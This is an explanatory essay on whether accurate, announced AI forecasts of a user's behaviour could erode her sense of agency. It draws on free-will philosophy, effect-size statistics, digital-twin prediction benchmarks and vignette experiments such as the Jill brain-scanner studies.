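# Could accurate AI forecasts of personal behaviour erode users' sense of agency?

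## The worry, its steps and the terms it uses

AI assistants increasingly have access to their users' calendars, messages, purchases and exercise records, which a model can use to estimate what a person will do next. Suppose an assistant tells its user at noon that she will probably skip her evening run. It bases this forecast on the fact that she has skipped most Tuesday runs since spring, slept badly, and has a last meeting that ends at six. This is an announced forecast, because she hears it before she acts. If the assistant didn't tell her the forecast but used it, for instance, to decide whether to send a reminder, it would be a private forecast.

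The worry about announced forecasts is that they may wear down people's sense of running their own lives, and that accurate ones may do so most. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her 2026 book *Prophecy*, gives a strong version. She holds that freedom needs an unpredictable future, and that accurate forecasts of people's fates bring us "that much closer to turning human beings into things". That is a claim about freedom itself. The psychological version is more modest and easier to test, because it breaks down into five steps:

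1. The forecast is accurate.
2. The user hears it and believes it.
3. She concludes that she is less free than she had thought.
4. She feels less in control of what she does.
5. She tries less, behaves worse or disowns responsibility for what she did.

In the runner's case, the assistant is usually right about her evenings, so she takes the noon message seriously. She concludes that the evening was never really hers to decide. By six o'clock, going or staying feels like something that happens to her. She stays on the sofa, and when her running partner complains, she says that the assistant predicted it.

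This route fails if any step fails. If the assistant is wrong as often as it is right, she will soon ignore it. If she believes the forecast but isn't bothered by it, because she has always known that she is a creature of habit, it won't affect her feeling of control. A false forecast would have the same effect on her that evening if she believed it, but accuracy matters over weeks because a run of correct forecasts gives her a reason to believe the next one.

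A forecast can also change behaviour directly, without changing anyone's beliefs about freedom. Véliz points out that predictions about people, unlike weather forecasts, can affect the outcome because they change what people expect and so what they do. The runner might hear the noon message, tell her partner not to wait, and then find that running alone in the dark no longer appeals to her. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling, because announcing it made the skipped run more likely. Or she might go for the run out of annoyance. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to act against a perceived threat to one's freedom, and a forecast that provokes it can be self-defeating. Véliz gives the example of Muhammad Ali, who predicted that his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier would be no contest. Frazier won, and on her account the boast had driven him to fight harder than ever.

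So if the runner stays at home after the message, that is poor evidence for the five-step chain. A researcher who wants to support the chain has to show changes in the middle steps, in what people believe about their freedom and how much control they feel, as well as a change in behaviour at the end. Few studies measure all three. The best-known experiments, on cheating, use texts that attack free will rather than forecasts.

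### Four ideas about oneself

The middle of the chain involves four similar ideas, and a study of one is easy to mistake for a study of another.

Belief in free will is the belief that people in general can choose and control what they do, and psychologists measure it by questionnaire. The runner holds this belief if she agrees that people who skip a run could have gone. This leaves a gap in the worry's chain of steps, because she might decide that she herself had no real choice this Tuesday and still believe in free will as firmly as before.

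In *Sense of Agency*, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard (2026) uses the term for a person's experience of being in control of what she does and of what she brings about by doing it. The runner has this experience when she turns left at the bridge, but not when a strong dog drags her round the corner. Haggard distinguishes the experience from who actually did what and from people's judgements about who did what. People sometimes feel that they have done something they have not done, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome. A forecast could therefore lower the runner's feeling of control without changing her actual control.

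The sense of agency also comes in degrees and at several levels, including the bodily sense of moving, the choice between actions, and reflection on what one could achieve. Haggard notes that most laboratory work has studied a button press that produces a tone. Those results may not apply to much larger choices, such as whether to go running tonight.

Self-efficacy, a concept introduced by the psychologist Albert Bandura, is confidence that one can do a particular task. The runner has it if she is sure she can run five kilometres after a bad night. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), a review that pools many experiments, distinguishes self-efficacy, where a person asks herself whether she can do something successfully, from free will, where she asks whether she has a choice and could freely choose otherwise.

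Julian Rotter's concept of locus of control describes whether a person habitually attributes outcomes to herself or to outside forces. A runner who blames her missed runs on poor planning has an internal locus of control, and one who blames the weather and her manager has an external one. Genschow and colleagues treat locus of control as a dimension of personality and belief in free will as an attitude.

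These can differ within one person. A physicist who thinks free will is an illusion may feel fully in control on every run, and a firm believer in free will may doubt that her knee will last to the park. Self-efficacy makes the effect of the noon message harder to interpret. A user who hears that she will probably skip may conclude that she is bad at keeping up a habit, and give up for that reason. Her reduced effort would fit the worry, but its cause would be doubt about her competence, not her freedom. An experimenter who measured only effort could not tell the two explanations apart.

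### Determinism, predictability, fatalism and outside control

A second group of ideas is about the world, and people who conclude "I am less free" from "it forecast me" usually rely on one of them.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, already settles whether the runner goes out tonight. Predictability is how well someone's behaviour can be forecast. A partner who knows that the runner never goes out in the rain can predict quite well what she will do on a wet Tuesday, without either of them needing a view about the laws of nature.

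People have long confused determinism with predictability, partly because of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1820 described determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore predict the whole future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says that for human beings and other finite predictors, the two are "simply not logically connected at all". In a chaotic system, differences too small to measure grow until they ruin any forecast, so a fully deterministic process can still be impossible to predict. Parts of the world can also be highly predictable even if determinism is false. The philosophers Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that a deterministic world with laws like ours need not be perfectly predictable by anyone.

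For the state of the world a month ago to determine tonight's run, it would have to include everything within a light-month of the runner, since light from that far away could still reach her eye and change her mind. The assistant has only her calendar and a sleep score. It works from causes close to the act, which look rather different from the remote physical causes that make determinism alarming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on and he is thirsty. Causes like these look more like his reasons for getting up than like external forces beyond his control. Tiredness and a late meeting are the runner's reasons in the same way, so a forecast based on them gives her no grounds to think that anything other than her own reasons moves her. A forecast based on cues she would not recognise as reasons, such as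 her typing speed, might unsettle her more.

Fatalism is the view that the outcome comes whatever one does. Ancient philosophers used this idea in the Idle Argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on fatalism. According to the argument, fate has already settled whether you will recover from your illness, and the outcome will come whether or not you consult a doctor, so consulting one is futile. Similarly, the runner will either run or skip whether or not she puts her shoes by the door, so she may as well leave them in the cupboard. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the conclusion does not follow, because you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. In the same way, the runner may be going to run because she put her shoes by the door.

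The mere truth of a forecast does not threaten free will. Philosophers agree almost universally that free will is compatible with there being truths about all our future actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*. But a user who reasons from "I will probably skip" to "it makes no difference what I do" has made the fatalist's mistake, and she may well stop trying even though the argument is bad.

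Outside control means that another person or a device steers what someone does, as when a manager schedules a compulsory call for the hour of the run. Véliz argues that forecasts of people become more accurate because somebody is determining what they will do. Her extreme case is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to predict. The prisoner shows that control makes people predictable, but people can also be predictable without being controlled. A waiter who can guess the runner's usual order, for example, has no control over her. Véliz's argument is stronger when the forecaster can also influence the outcome. An assistant that forecasts a skipped run and then suggests a film for seven o'clock makes its forecast more likely to come true.

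People also treat some of these ideas as separate when they answer questionnaires. Researchers try to weaken belief in free will with texts, sets of statements or videos, called anti-free-will manipulations. Genschow and colleagues found that after such manipulations participants agreed more with determinism and somewhat more with fatalism, but their belief that life is unpredictable showed no detectable change. These results do not show whether people who learn how predictable they are start to doubt their freedom.

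### How to read the numbers

Researchers in this field mostly compare the average scores of two groups and report the difference as Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ, and g includes a small correction for small samples. Dividing the difference between group averages by the standard deviation lets readers compare results from different questionnaires. Across 119 experiments, Genschow and colleagues found that anti-free-will manipulations lowered belief in free will by g = 0.29. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 61% of the untreated group score above the average treated person, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Wikipedia's *Effect size* describes this conversion, which uses the area under the normal curve.

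The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* also interprets g by how often a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group. The table applies both interpretations to the free-will result and to two of the chapter's examples.

| Comparison | g | Higher group above the lower group's average | Random member of the higher group ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
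| Belief in free will: neutral material against anti-free-will manipulation | 0.18 | 57% | 55% |
| Belief in free will: all comparison groups against anti-free-will manipulation | 0.29 | 61% | 58% |
| Effort: working alone against working in a group | 0.43 | 67% | 62% |
| Height: Dutch men against Dutch women, aged 21 | 2.0 | 98% | 92% |

The two free-will rows differ because some experimenters gave their comparison groups messages in favour of free will, which widened the gap between the groups. Both rows report changes in belief, not behaviour.

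A 95% confidence interval gives a range around an estimate; for the 0.29, it runs from 0.22 to 0.35. If researchers repeated a study many times and built an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, but this does not give any single interval a 95% chance of containing it (see the companion chapter *Confidence Intervals*). A result is statistically significant if the interval excludes zero, but in a very large sample a significant effect can still be trivial. For example, Facebook's 2014 experiment on mood found a significant rise in negative words of d = 0.001 in a comparison of about 300,000 users (d is g without the small-sample correction).

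Preregistration means that researchers file their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, so that readers can tell a planned test from one chosen because it came out well. Small-study bias is the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, often because null results go unpublished. Researchers can check for this by comparing published and unpublished work. Genschow and colleagues found an average effect on belief in free will of 0.51 in published experiments and 0.23 in unpublished ones.

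Effects also shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose that stronger belief in the forecast weakens a user's belief in her own freedom, which weakens her feeling of control, which reduces her effort. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a change of one standard deviation at any step changes the next by 0.3 standard deviations. In a simple linear model these effects multiply, so one standard deviation more belief in the forecast reduces effort by 0.027 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A researcher would need more than ten thousand participants to detect that reliably.

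## How accurately AI forecasts one person's choices, and how accurate people think it is

The worry begins with an accurate forecast. How accurate the assistant's noon message can be depends on what goes into it.

The simplest forecast uses only the runner's own history. If she has skipped 16 of her last 20 Tuesday runs, an assistant that predicts a skip every Tuesday will be right about 80% of the time for as long as her habits last. This takes no artificial intelligence. To do better, the assistant has to use information that changes from one Tuesday to the next, such as how she slept or when her last meeting ends.

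If she installed the assistant yesterday, it has no record of her past choices and must base its forecast on similar people. Perhaps 60% of office workers in their thirties skip an evening run after a late meeting, so the assistant predicts that she will too. Everyone in that group gets the same forecast, including the few who never miss a run.

To forecast what one person would say or do next, a developer can prompt a language model with text about her, such as her past survey answers or a log of what she did. The model has learned what to expect of people in general from an enormous amount of training text, and the prompt shifts those expectations towards her. Researchers call a model used in this way a digital twin. Much of the disagreement about how accurate these forecasts are is about how far the prompt actually shifts the answer.

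### Predicting the next few minutes on a phone

Phone assistants that guess what their user wants are the closest thing to the runner's assistant. *FingerTip 20K* (2025), a benchmark for such assistants, gives the model a profile of the user, the time, the current setting, up to 20 things the user recently wanted to do, and the first few screenshots of what the user is doing now. The model must then predict, in one sentence, which app the user wants and for what purpose.

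Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, write a similar task as a formula:

predicted next intention = f(past intentions, current time, persona)

An intention here is a specific errand, such as ordering an iced coffee through a particular app, and the persona is a profile that a language model wrote from the user's earlier behaviour. The real data came from 90 people's phones over two months in 2024, and a language model then generated many more users and errands. Extra training on this data raised the score for predicting intentions by 10.25 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from better prediction of the generated users, whose behaviour is probably more regular than that of real people.

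Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, using only real behaviour, in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. A model turned a month of continuous phone screenshots from 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers trained a separate predictor, called LongNAP, for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week.

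LongNAP predicts a user's next eight actions in two stages. It first writes a rough guess about what is going on, based on the user's last 16 actions, and uses that guess to search notes from earlier in the month. It then revises the guess using the notes it finds and lists the next eight actions. For example, if a researcher has just opened some harsh reviews of a paper, the search might find notes that this person puts off writing, prefers one messaging app and tends to share work out among colleagues. The model might then predict that the researcher will check the experiment results and message the co-authors. During training, the system compares its predictions with what the user did next and rewards the notes and guesses that came closest.

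Another language model scored each list from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the real sequence. A score of 0.5 roughly means that the predicted actions match, though some details or their order may differ. LongNAP reached that level in 17.1% of cases. The figure rose to 25.9% when Shaikh and colleagues had it make 20 predictions for each moment and kept only the moments where those predictions agreed most closely.

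So even its most confident forecasts were wrong about three times in four. That is still far better than chance, because a phone user could do thousands of different things next. The runner can only go out or stay in, so the percentages for the two kinds of question can't be compared directly. The forecasts also covered only around two minutes, or eight actions averaging about 15 seconds each. Some people were much easier to predict than others, with average similarity scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46.

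### Predicting survey answers

Most research on digital twins predicts people's answers rather than their actions. For the dataset in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. The researchers gave a language model most of each person's answers but held back those from 17 tasks, mainly classic experiments on judgement and a set of 40 shopping decisions. The model, acting as the person's digital twin, then had to answer the held-back questions as that person would.

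For a yes/no question, the twin scored 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. For questions with a scale, it could earn partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. The twins' average accuracy was 71.72%.

People don't answer perfectly consistently either. When the same participants repeated the held-back tasks at least two weeks later, their new answers matched their old ones with an accuracy of 81.72%. Researchers often treat this as a rough ceiling and divide by it, which gives the normalised accuracy:

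71.72 / 81.72 ≈ 0.88

This is the source of the claim that a digital twin is 88% as accurate as the person herself. It sounds close to complete knowledge, but Toubia and colleagues also report that random guessing scored 59.17%, because partial credit rewards even careless answers. Random guessing therefore has a normalised accuracy of 72%. If zero stands for guessing and 100% for people's own consistency, the twins come out at 56%:

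(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) ≈ 0.56

To build the best-known twins, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk for two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, then put each transcript in a model's prompt. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the results as normalised accuracies. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the interview twins scored 0.83, or 0.86 when the model also had survey answers. Earlier accounts of the same project give 85%. Twins that had only demographic facts, such as age and sex, already scored 0.74. The interview twins scored lower, at 0.66, in economic games, where participants make choices about money.

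Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training an existing language model on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, this improved its predictions for people outside the training data and for new kinds of task. But a model can get much better at predicting what participants do in experiments without getting better at telling them apart. In a follow-up benchmark, Binz and colleagues found that asking an ordinary chat model to play a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

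### Why 88% and 0.2 are compatible

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of Twin-2K-500 participants with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes. These came from 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of news. The average correlation between twins and people was only about 0.2.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Here it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. It is 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 means that, for two people picked at random, comparing their twins' answers would correctly identify which person gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

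Yet the same twins had an accuracy of 0.748, slightly higher than in the original study. Peng and colleagues also ran the test with less information in the prompt, and comparing the results explains most of the discrepancy.

| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
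| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model given no information about the person was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than her digital twin. Most of the accuracy above guessing came from general expectations about how people answer. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts improved accuracy by almost nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant. The answers improved the correlation more.

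The paper gives an example of how this can happen. Two people with similar backgrounds rate how much they feel a lack of control, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so it is one point off each time. Given their full histories, it predicts 3 and 5, which is no more accurate but puts the two people in the right order.

A system can also score high without knowing anything specific to the individual, and this matters more for an assistant. Suppose that 90 of 100 users would accept a free upgrade to their phone plan. A system that predicts "accept" for everyone is right 90% of the time. If people repeat their own choice 92% of the time, the system's normalised accuracy is 98%, although it contains no information about which ten users will refuse. The 90% is a base rate, the share of people who make a given choice, and a high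 score means little until one subtracts the accuracy achievable from the base rate alone.

Correlations also depend on how researchers calculate them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks and found accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%, similar to the original study's. When they compared different people's answers to one question, most correlations were below 0.3. When they compared one person's answers across several questions, the correlations were medium to large. A model can raise the second kind of correlation by predicting which questions nearly everyone answers with a high number. For example, someone who had never met the runner could guess that she likes holidays more than dental appointments. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated its correlations across questions, which helps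 to explain why they were much higher.

The correlation can exceed 0.2, however. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, which would put about 70% of random pairs in the right order. One likely reason is that the held-back questions came from the same survey as the prompt. A model can infer a good deal about a person's answers on work and family from her earlier answers about her job and household. The 19 studies asked about new subjects, which were less closely related to the earlier answers. A twin's ability to distinguish people therefore seems to depend heavily on how closely the new question relates to something the person has already answered.

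### Tests from September and November 2026

Two evaluations from the autumn of 2026 looked more closely at what twins add to knowledge of the individual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) reanalysed 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments, each of which showed two groups different versions of a question. The framing experiment, for example, varied whether the wording stressed gains or losses. This shifted people's preference for a risky option by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' preference by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well.

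Wang and colleagues then compared people only with others who had seen the same wording, to test whether the twins predicted who would answer higher than the rest of that group. The correlation was 0.003 in the framing experiment, and the median across the 12 experiments was 0.028. The twins reproduced the wording's average effect but contained almost no information about who would depart from that average.

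Those twins ran on a small model from 2025, so the researchers added a test with newer models on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, a topic where knowing someone's party ought to help. Moving from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 raised the average correlation from 0.190 to 0.222, but the newer Qwen model did slightly worse than the older one (0.187 against 0.195). None of the studies described here tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better. But a stronger model can help only so much if the prompt contains little information relevant to the question.

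Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models also filled it in without any posts. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points with the posts and 0.58 without them. The average error for Gemma, a smaller model, was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them.

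The error also varied widely between people. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Since most people in this sample scored high on openness, a model that rates nearly everyone as fairly open would produce the same pattern. The study used old and mostly small models, and the posts were short. Still, it suggests that forecasts are worst for people who are unlike most others, and these are the people for whom a personal forecast would improve most on a guess from the base rate.

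Twins also tend to make more sensible choices than the people they model. In one task that Toubia and colleagues used, participants decided whether to accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused it, but only 4% of the twins did. An assistant with the same bias would be poor at predicting lapses, and might predict that the runner will go out because running is good for her.

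### Habits, survey answers and rare decisions

These results cover habits and survey answers, two of the things an assistant might forecast. Habits are easier to forecast because they repeat. Every Tuesday adds a new example of the runner's behaviour, and both she and the assistant's developer can check the forecast the next morning. Survey answers don't build up such a record, and answering a question is different from acting. For example, one of the 19 studies asked people how likely they would be to apply for a particular job.

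Rare life decisions give an assistant too few past cases to work out a rate. The runner, for example, may change career only once or twice. A forecast that she will leave her job next year has to rely on data about similar people and any hints in her messages. None of the benchmarks above tests this kind of decision, so their scores don't show how accurate such a forecast would be. Yet a forecast about her career or marriage would probably affect her sense of running her own life more than one about a skipped run.

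The success of AI systems in forecasting contests in 2026 does not establish how accurately they can forecast one person's choices. Those contests concern public events, such as elections, that anyone can read about in the news. Forecasting what a private person will do on Tuesday evening depends on information about that person, so skill at forecasting public events may not carry over.

All the benchmark scores above are also for private forecasts, and announcing them might have changed what people did.

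### How accurate people think the forecasts are

The second step in the worry is that the user believes the forecast, which may depend less on its accuracy than one would expect. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their own investing behaviour. Participants first completed astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game, so the predictions seemed to rest on information about them. Each person then received three predictions, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants got positive predictions and half got negative ones.

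Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal the predictions seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The reference case in the researchers' statistical model is a woman with a bachelor's degree who received positive predictions. Her expected validity rating for the AI prediction was 5.1, well above the midpoint of 4. The astrology prediction scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality prediction scored about the same as the AI one.

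Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the made-up predictions convincing, though this holds better for positive predictions than for negative ones. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower on validity, which puts the same reference person's rating at 3.9, just below the midpoint. Lee's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), reports the same preference for positive predictions on all four ratings. The noon message about a skipped run is mildly negative, so the runner may resist it more than she would a forecast that she will keep up her training.

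The four ratings also differed from one another. The reference person would rate a positive AI prediction about 5.3 for being personal but only 4.2 for being reliable. People can feel that a prediction describes them well without being ready to depend on it, and the worry about agency requires that they be ready to depend on it.

People who believed the astrology and personality predictions more also tended to believe the AI prediction more. So did people who had stronger paranormal beliefs, viewed AI more positively or were interested in investing. Thinking more analytically made no detectable difference to how valid the predictions seemed. The researchers call this pattern "rational superstition". Part of it may arise because some people give high ratings to almost anything, and would rate all three predictions highly whatever they thought of AI.

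Lee and colleagues also suggest that the Barnum effect may be at work. This is the tendency to accept vague, general statements as highly accurate descriptions of oneself, and it helps explain the appeal of horoscopes. Suppose the assistant tells the runner, "You sometimps put off exercise when work gets busy, but you feel better once you have gone." This fits nearly everyone who runs, and nothing she does on a single evening could disprove it. "You will skip tonight's run" is much easier to disprove, because she will know by bedtime whether it was true. An assistant that mixes specific forecasts with vague remarks could seem to know her better than its record justifies.

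The experiment shows that people can believe a forecast that isn't accurate. The researchers varied whether the predictions were positive or negative but never compared accurate predictions with inaccurate ones, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy makes a difference. A user can check a daily or weekly forecast against what she does, though it may take her a while to find out how good it is. If an assistant tossed a coin each Tuesday to make its prediction, about one user in five would still see it get at least four of the first five weeks right. And if the runner skips 80% of her runs, an assistant that always predicts a skip will be right 80% of the time without any insight into her evenings. A forecast about her career gives her no record to check, so her belief in it would have to rest on how the message sounds, whether she likes what it says and what she already thinks of AI.

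## Whether people think being predictable rules out free will

Suppose that the runner has come to trust the assistant's forecasts. For the worry to hold, she must now conclude that she is less free than she had thought. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. The assistant correctly predicted that I would skip tonight's run.
2. If it could predict that, I could not have done anything else.
3. If I could not have done anything else, I did not skip the run freely.
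4. So I did not skip the run freely.

Premise 2 rests on a confusion between what she would do and what she could do. Her partner can predict with near certainty that she won't steal his wallet, because he knows she is honest, but nobody takes this to mean that she is unable to steal it. An assistant that predicts she won't run on Tuesdays, and is right about four times in five, gives the premise even less support, because she did run on the other Tuesdays.

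Incompatibilists, the philosophers who think that determinism would rule out free will, have a better argument that the runner could not have done anything else. *No Easy Compatibilism* sets it out. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail that she stays at home tonight. To go running instead, she would have to be free to act in a way that conflicts with the actual past or the actual laws. She can't change either, so she can't go. But this argument assumes that determinism is true, and the assistant's record is no evidence for that. The noon message need not worry an incompatibilist, since a tired person may be likely to stay in and still be able to go running.

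Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true. On their view, the assistant can foresee the runner's choice because the choice comes from her own reasons. If she had cared more about tonight's run, she would have gone, and a good forecaster would have predicted that instead. The philosopher Knowles (2025) defends a version of this view by looking at excuses. A locked door excuses someone for not leaving the house because it is an external obstacle, but the fact that anyone exactly like them would have stayed in does not excuse them.

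When asking whether she could have gone, compatibilists hold her circumstances fixed but let her wishes vary, while incompatibilists hold everything fixed, including the state of her brain.

### What people mean by free will

The worry depends on the runner's own idea of free will, and she may never have thought about determinism. Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants from countries including the United States, India, Turkey and Germany. Most of these people thought of free will mainly as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they also thought free will requires a soul or requires determinism to be false. The main finding applies best to educated Americans.

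A correct forecast doesn't threaten free will in this everyday sense. The runner who stays in because she is tired is acting on her own wishes, and nobody is forcing her.

Questionnaires also suggest that many people see no conflict between free will and determinism. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* notes that belief in one is often uncorrelated with belief in the other. If people saw a conflict, those who believed more strongly in one should believe less in the other. Feldman and Chandrashekar found, however, that laypeople generally saw the universe as leaving room for undetermined human choices, and were confident about it. People may believe that their choices are undetermined without thinking that their freedom depends on it.

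### Jill and the brain scanner

To test whether people think being predictable rules out free will, researchers give them a vignette, a short story followed by questions. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues used one about a supercomputer that accurately predicts the future in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006). Most participants in their studies judged that people in deterministic stories could have free will, according to a summary in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012).

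Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, replaced the supercomputer with a brain scanner. They were responding to writers such as Sam Harris, who imagined a device that could report what you were about to think and do, and concluded that it would show the feeling of freedom to be an illusion. If most people shared his idea of free will, reading about such a device should lead them to say that nobody has free will.

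*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, gives the text and detailed results of one version. In it, a woman named Jill wears a lightweight scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to correctly predict every decision before she is aware of making it. On election day they predict that she will vote for Smith as president and Green as governor, and she does. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. The neuroscientists can't alter her brain activity.

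The researchers analysed answers from 122 Georgia State University students who passed attention and comprehension checks. About 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 87% agreed that what she did during the experiment was "up to her". Only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed.

In a second version, which 166 people read, the neuroscientists could also change Jill's decisions without her noticing. They altered one of her votes and left the other alone.

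| What the neuroscientists did | Did Jill vote of her own free will? | Was she responsible for her vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the vote and had no power to alter it | 91% said yes | 90% said yes |
| Could have altered the vote but left it alone | 74% said yes | 83% said yes |
| Altered the vote | 80% said no | 74% said no |

The last row shows that participants' willingness to call Jill free depended on what happened to her. The middle row may be more relevant to AI assistants, because fewer participants called her vote free when the neuroscientists could have interfered with it, even though they didn't. An assistant that forecasts that its user will skip a run can usually also send reminders or suggest a film, so the user might worry about its influence even on evenings when it does nothing.

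Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter got similar results when they put more stress on the mind being physical, and when they replaced the scanner with mind readers. Students at one university are a narrow sample, but Nahmias and Thompson report a survey of 330 people chosen to match the American population. In that survey, 74% agreed that people could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws of human behaviour.

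Unlike the runner, Jill never hears what the neuroscientists have predicted. The results show that most people don't think such private forecasts make someone else unfree. They don't show how people would react to hearing a forecast about themselves.

### Whether participants accepted the story

Participants may have called Jill free because they never fully accepted that her decisions were perfectly predictable. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, tested this in six experiments. They suspected that readers add their own belief that choices are undetermined to the story, as they might picture a stone castle when the author wrote only "castle". They call this importing if the added detail fits the story, and intrusion if it contradicts it.

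In the first experiment, 102 people read either the original prediction story or the manipulation story, which stayed on the screen while they answered. As before, 94% of those who read about prediction said that Jill chose freely, while everyone who read about manipulation said that she didn't. The researchers then looked at how those who called the predicted Jill free answered three further questions:

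- 69% said that she could have voted for someone else after the predictive brain activity had occurred.
- 81% said that she could have done so after becoming aware of how she was going to vote.
- 84% said that she could have changed her mind at that point.

Sixty per cent gave all three answers. Rose and colleagues count this as intrusion because, if the prediction is always right, Jill cannot vote differently once the brain activity has occurred.

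A compatibilist can object that "could" is ambiguous. Participants may have meant that Jill would have voted differently if she had wanted to, which is consistent with the story. The question in the fifth experiment was harder to interpret that way. Participants read a simpler story in which scientists predict which hand Jill will use to press a button, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still choose the other hand. Agreement averaged 5.2 after the prediction story and 3.1 after the manipulation story. This is better evidence that people were picturing an undetermined choice, although only 68 people took part.

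Other results are less clear. In the third experiment, only 24% of those who called Jill free said she could have used her other hand after the brain activity had occurred. That is no higher than the 29% among people who read about manipulation and called her unfree.

In the sixth experiment, participants imagined that the universe was recreated exactly as it had been just before Jill's decision, and estimated the chance that she would use the other hand this time. After the prediction story, 69% gave an answer other than 0% or 100%, which the researchers took to mean that these participants saw the choice as undetermined. But 48% also did so after the manipulation story. Some of them may have thought the scientists would pick a different hand the second time, and some people may just avoid extreme answers.

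Nahmias (2015), in *Obama's BRAIN and Free Will*, had already considered whether participants "just didn't get it". He thought this was probably true of some but unlikely for most, given their pattern of answers. In the Georgia State study, 80% said that the technology was possible, and those who disagreed mostly mentioned the complexity of the brain, the cost, or moral and legal objections. Most participants were therefore willing to entertain the idea of a perfect scanner, but they may not have kept its implications in mind when they judged Jill's vote, which is what Rose and colleagues tested.

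The researchers agree that people call Jill free but disagree about why. Nahmias and his co-authors think that most people see no conflict between prediction and freedom. Rose and colleagues think that people keep assuming choices are undetermined even when a story rules this out, and expect this assumption to survive advances in neuroscience. Either explanation counts against the worry, because in both cases people still believe in free will after learning of a perfect predictor.

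The two explanations might have different implications for how people react to a long run of correct forecasts. If people call Jill free only because they don't really accept that she is perfectly predictable, a user whose assistant was never wrong might eventually doubt her own freedom. Existing assistants are wrong often enough to make this unlikely, because each time the runner goes out after a forecast that she would skip, she gets new evidence that she can act against a forecast.

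### Bypassing

A minority did think the scanner would rule out free will. Nahmias and his colleagues suggest that most of these people took the story to mean that Jill's thinking made no difference to her vote. Philosophers call this bypassing, because the causes of the action seem to go around the person's beliefs, wishes and reasons. The runner would be thinking this way if she believed she would stay in tonight however much she wanted to run.

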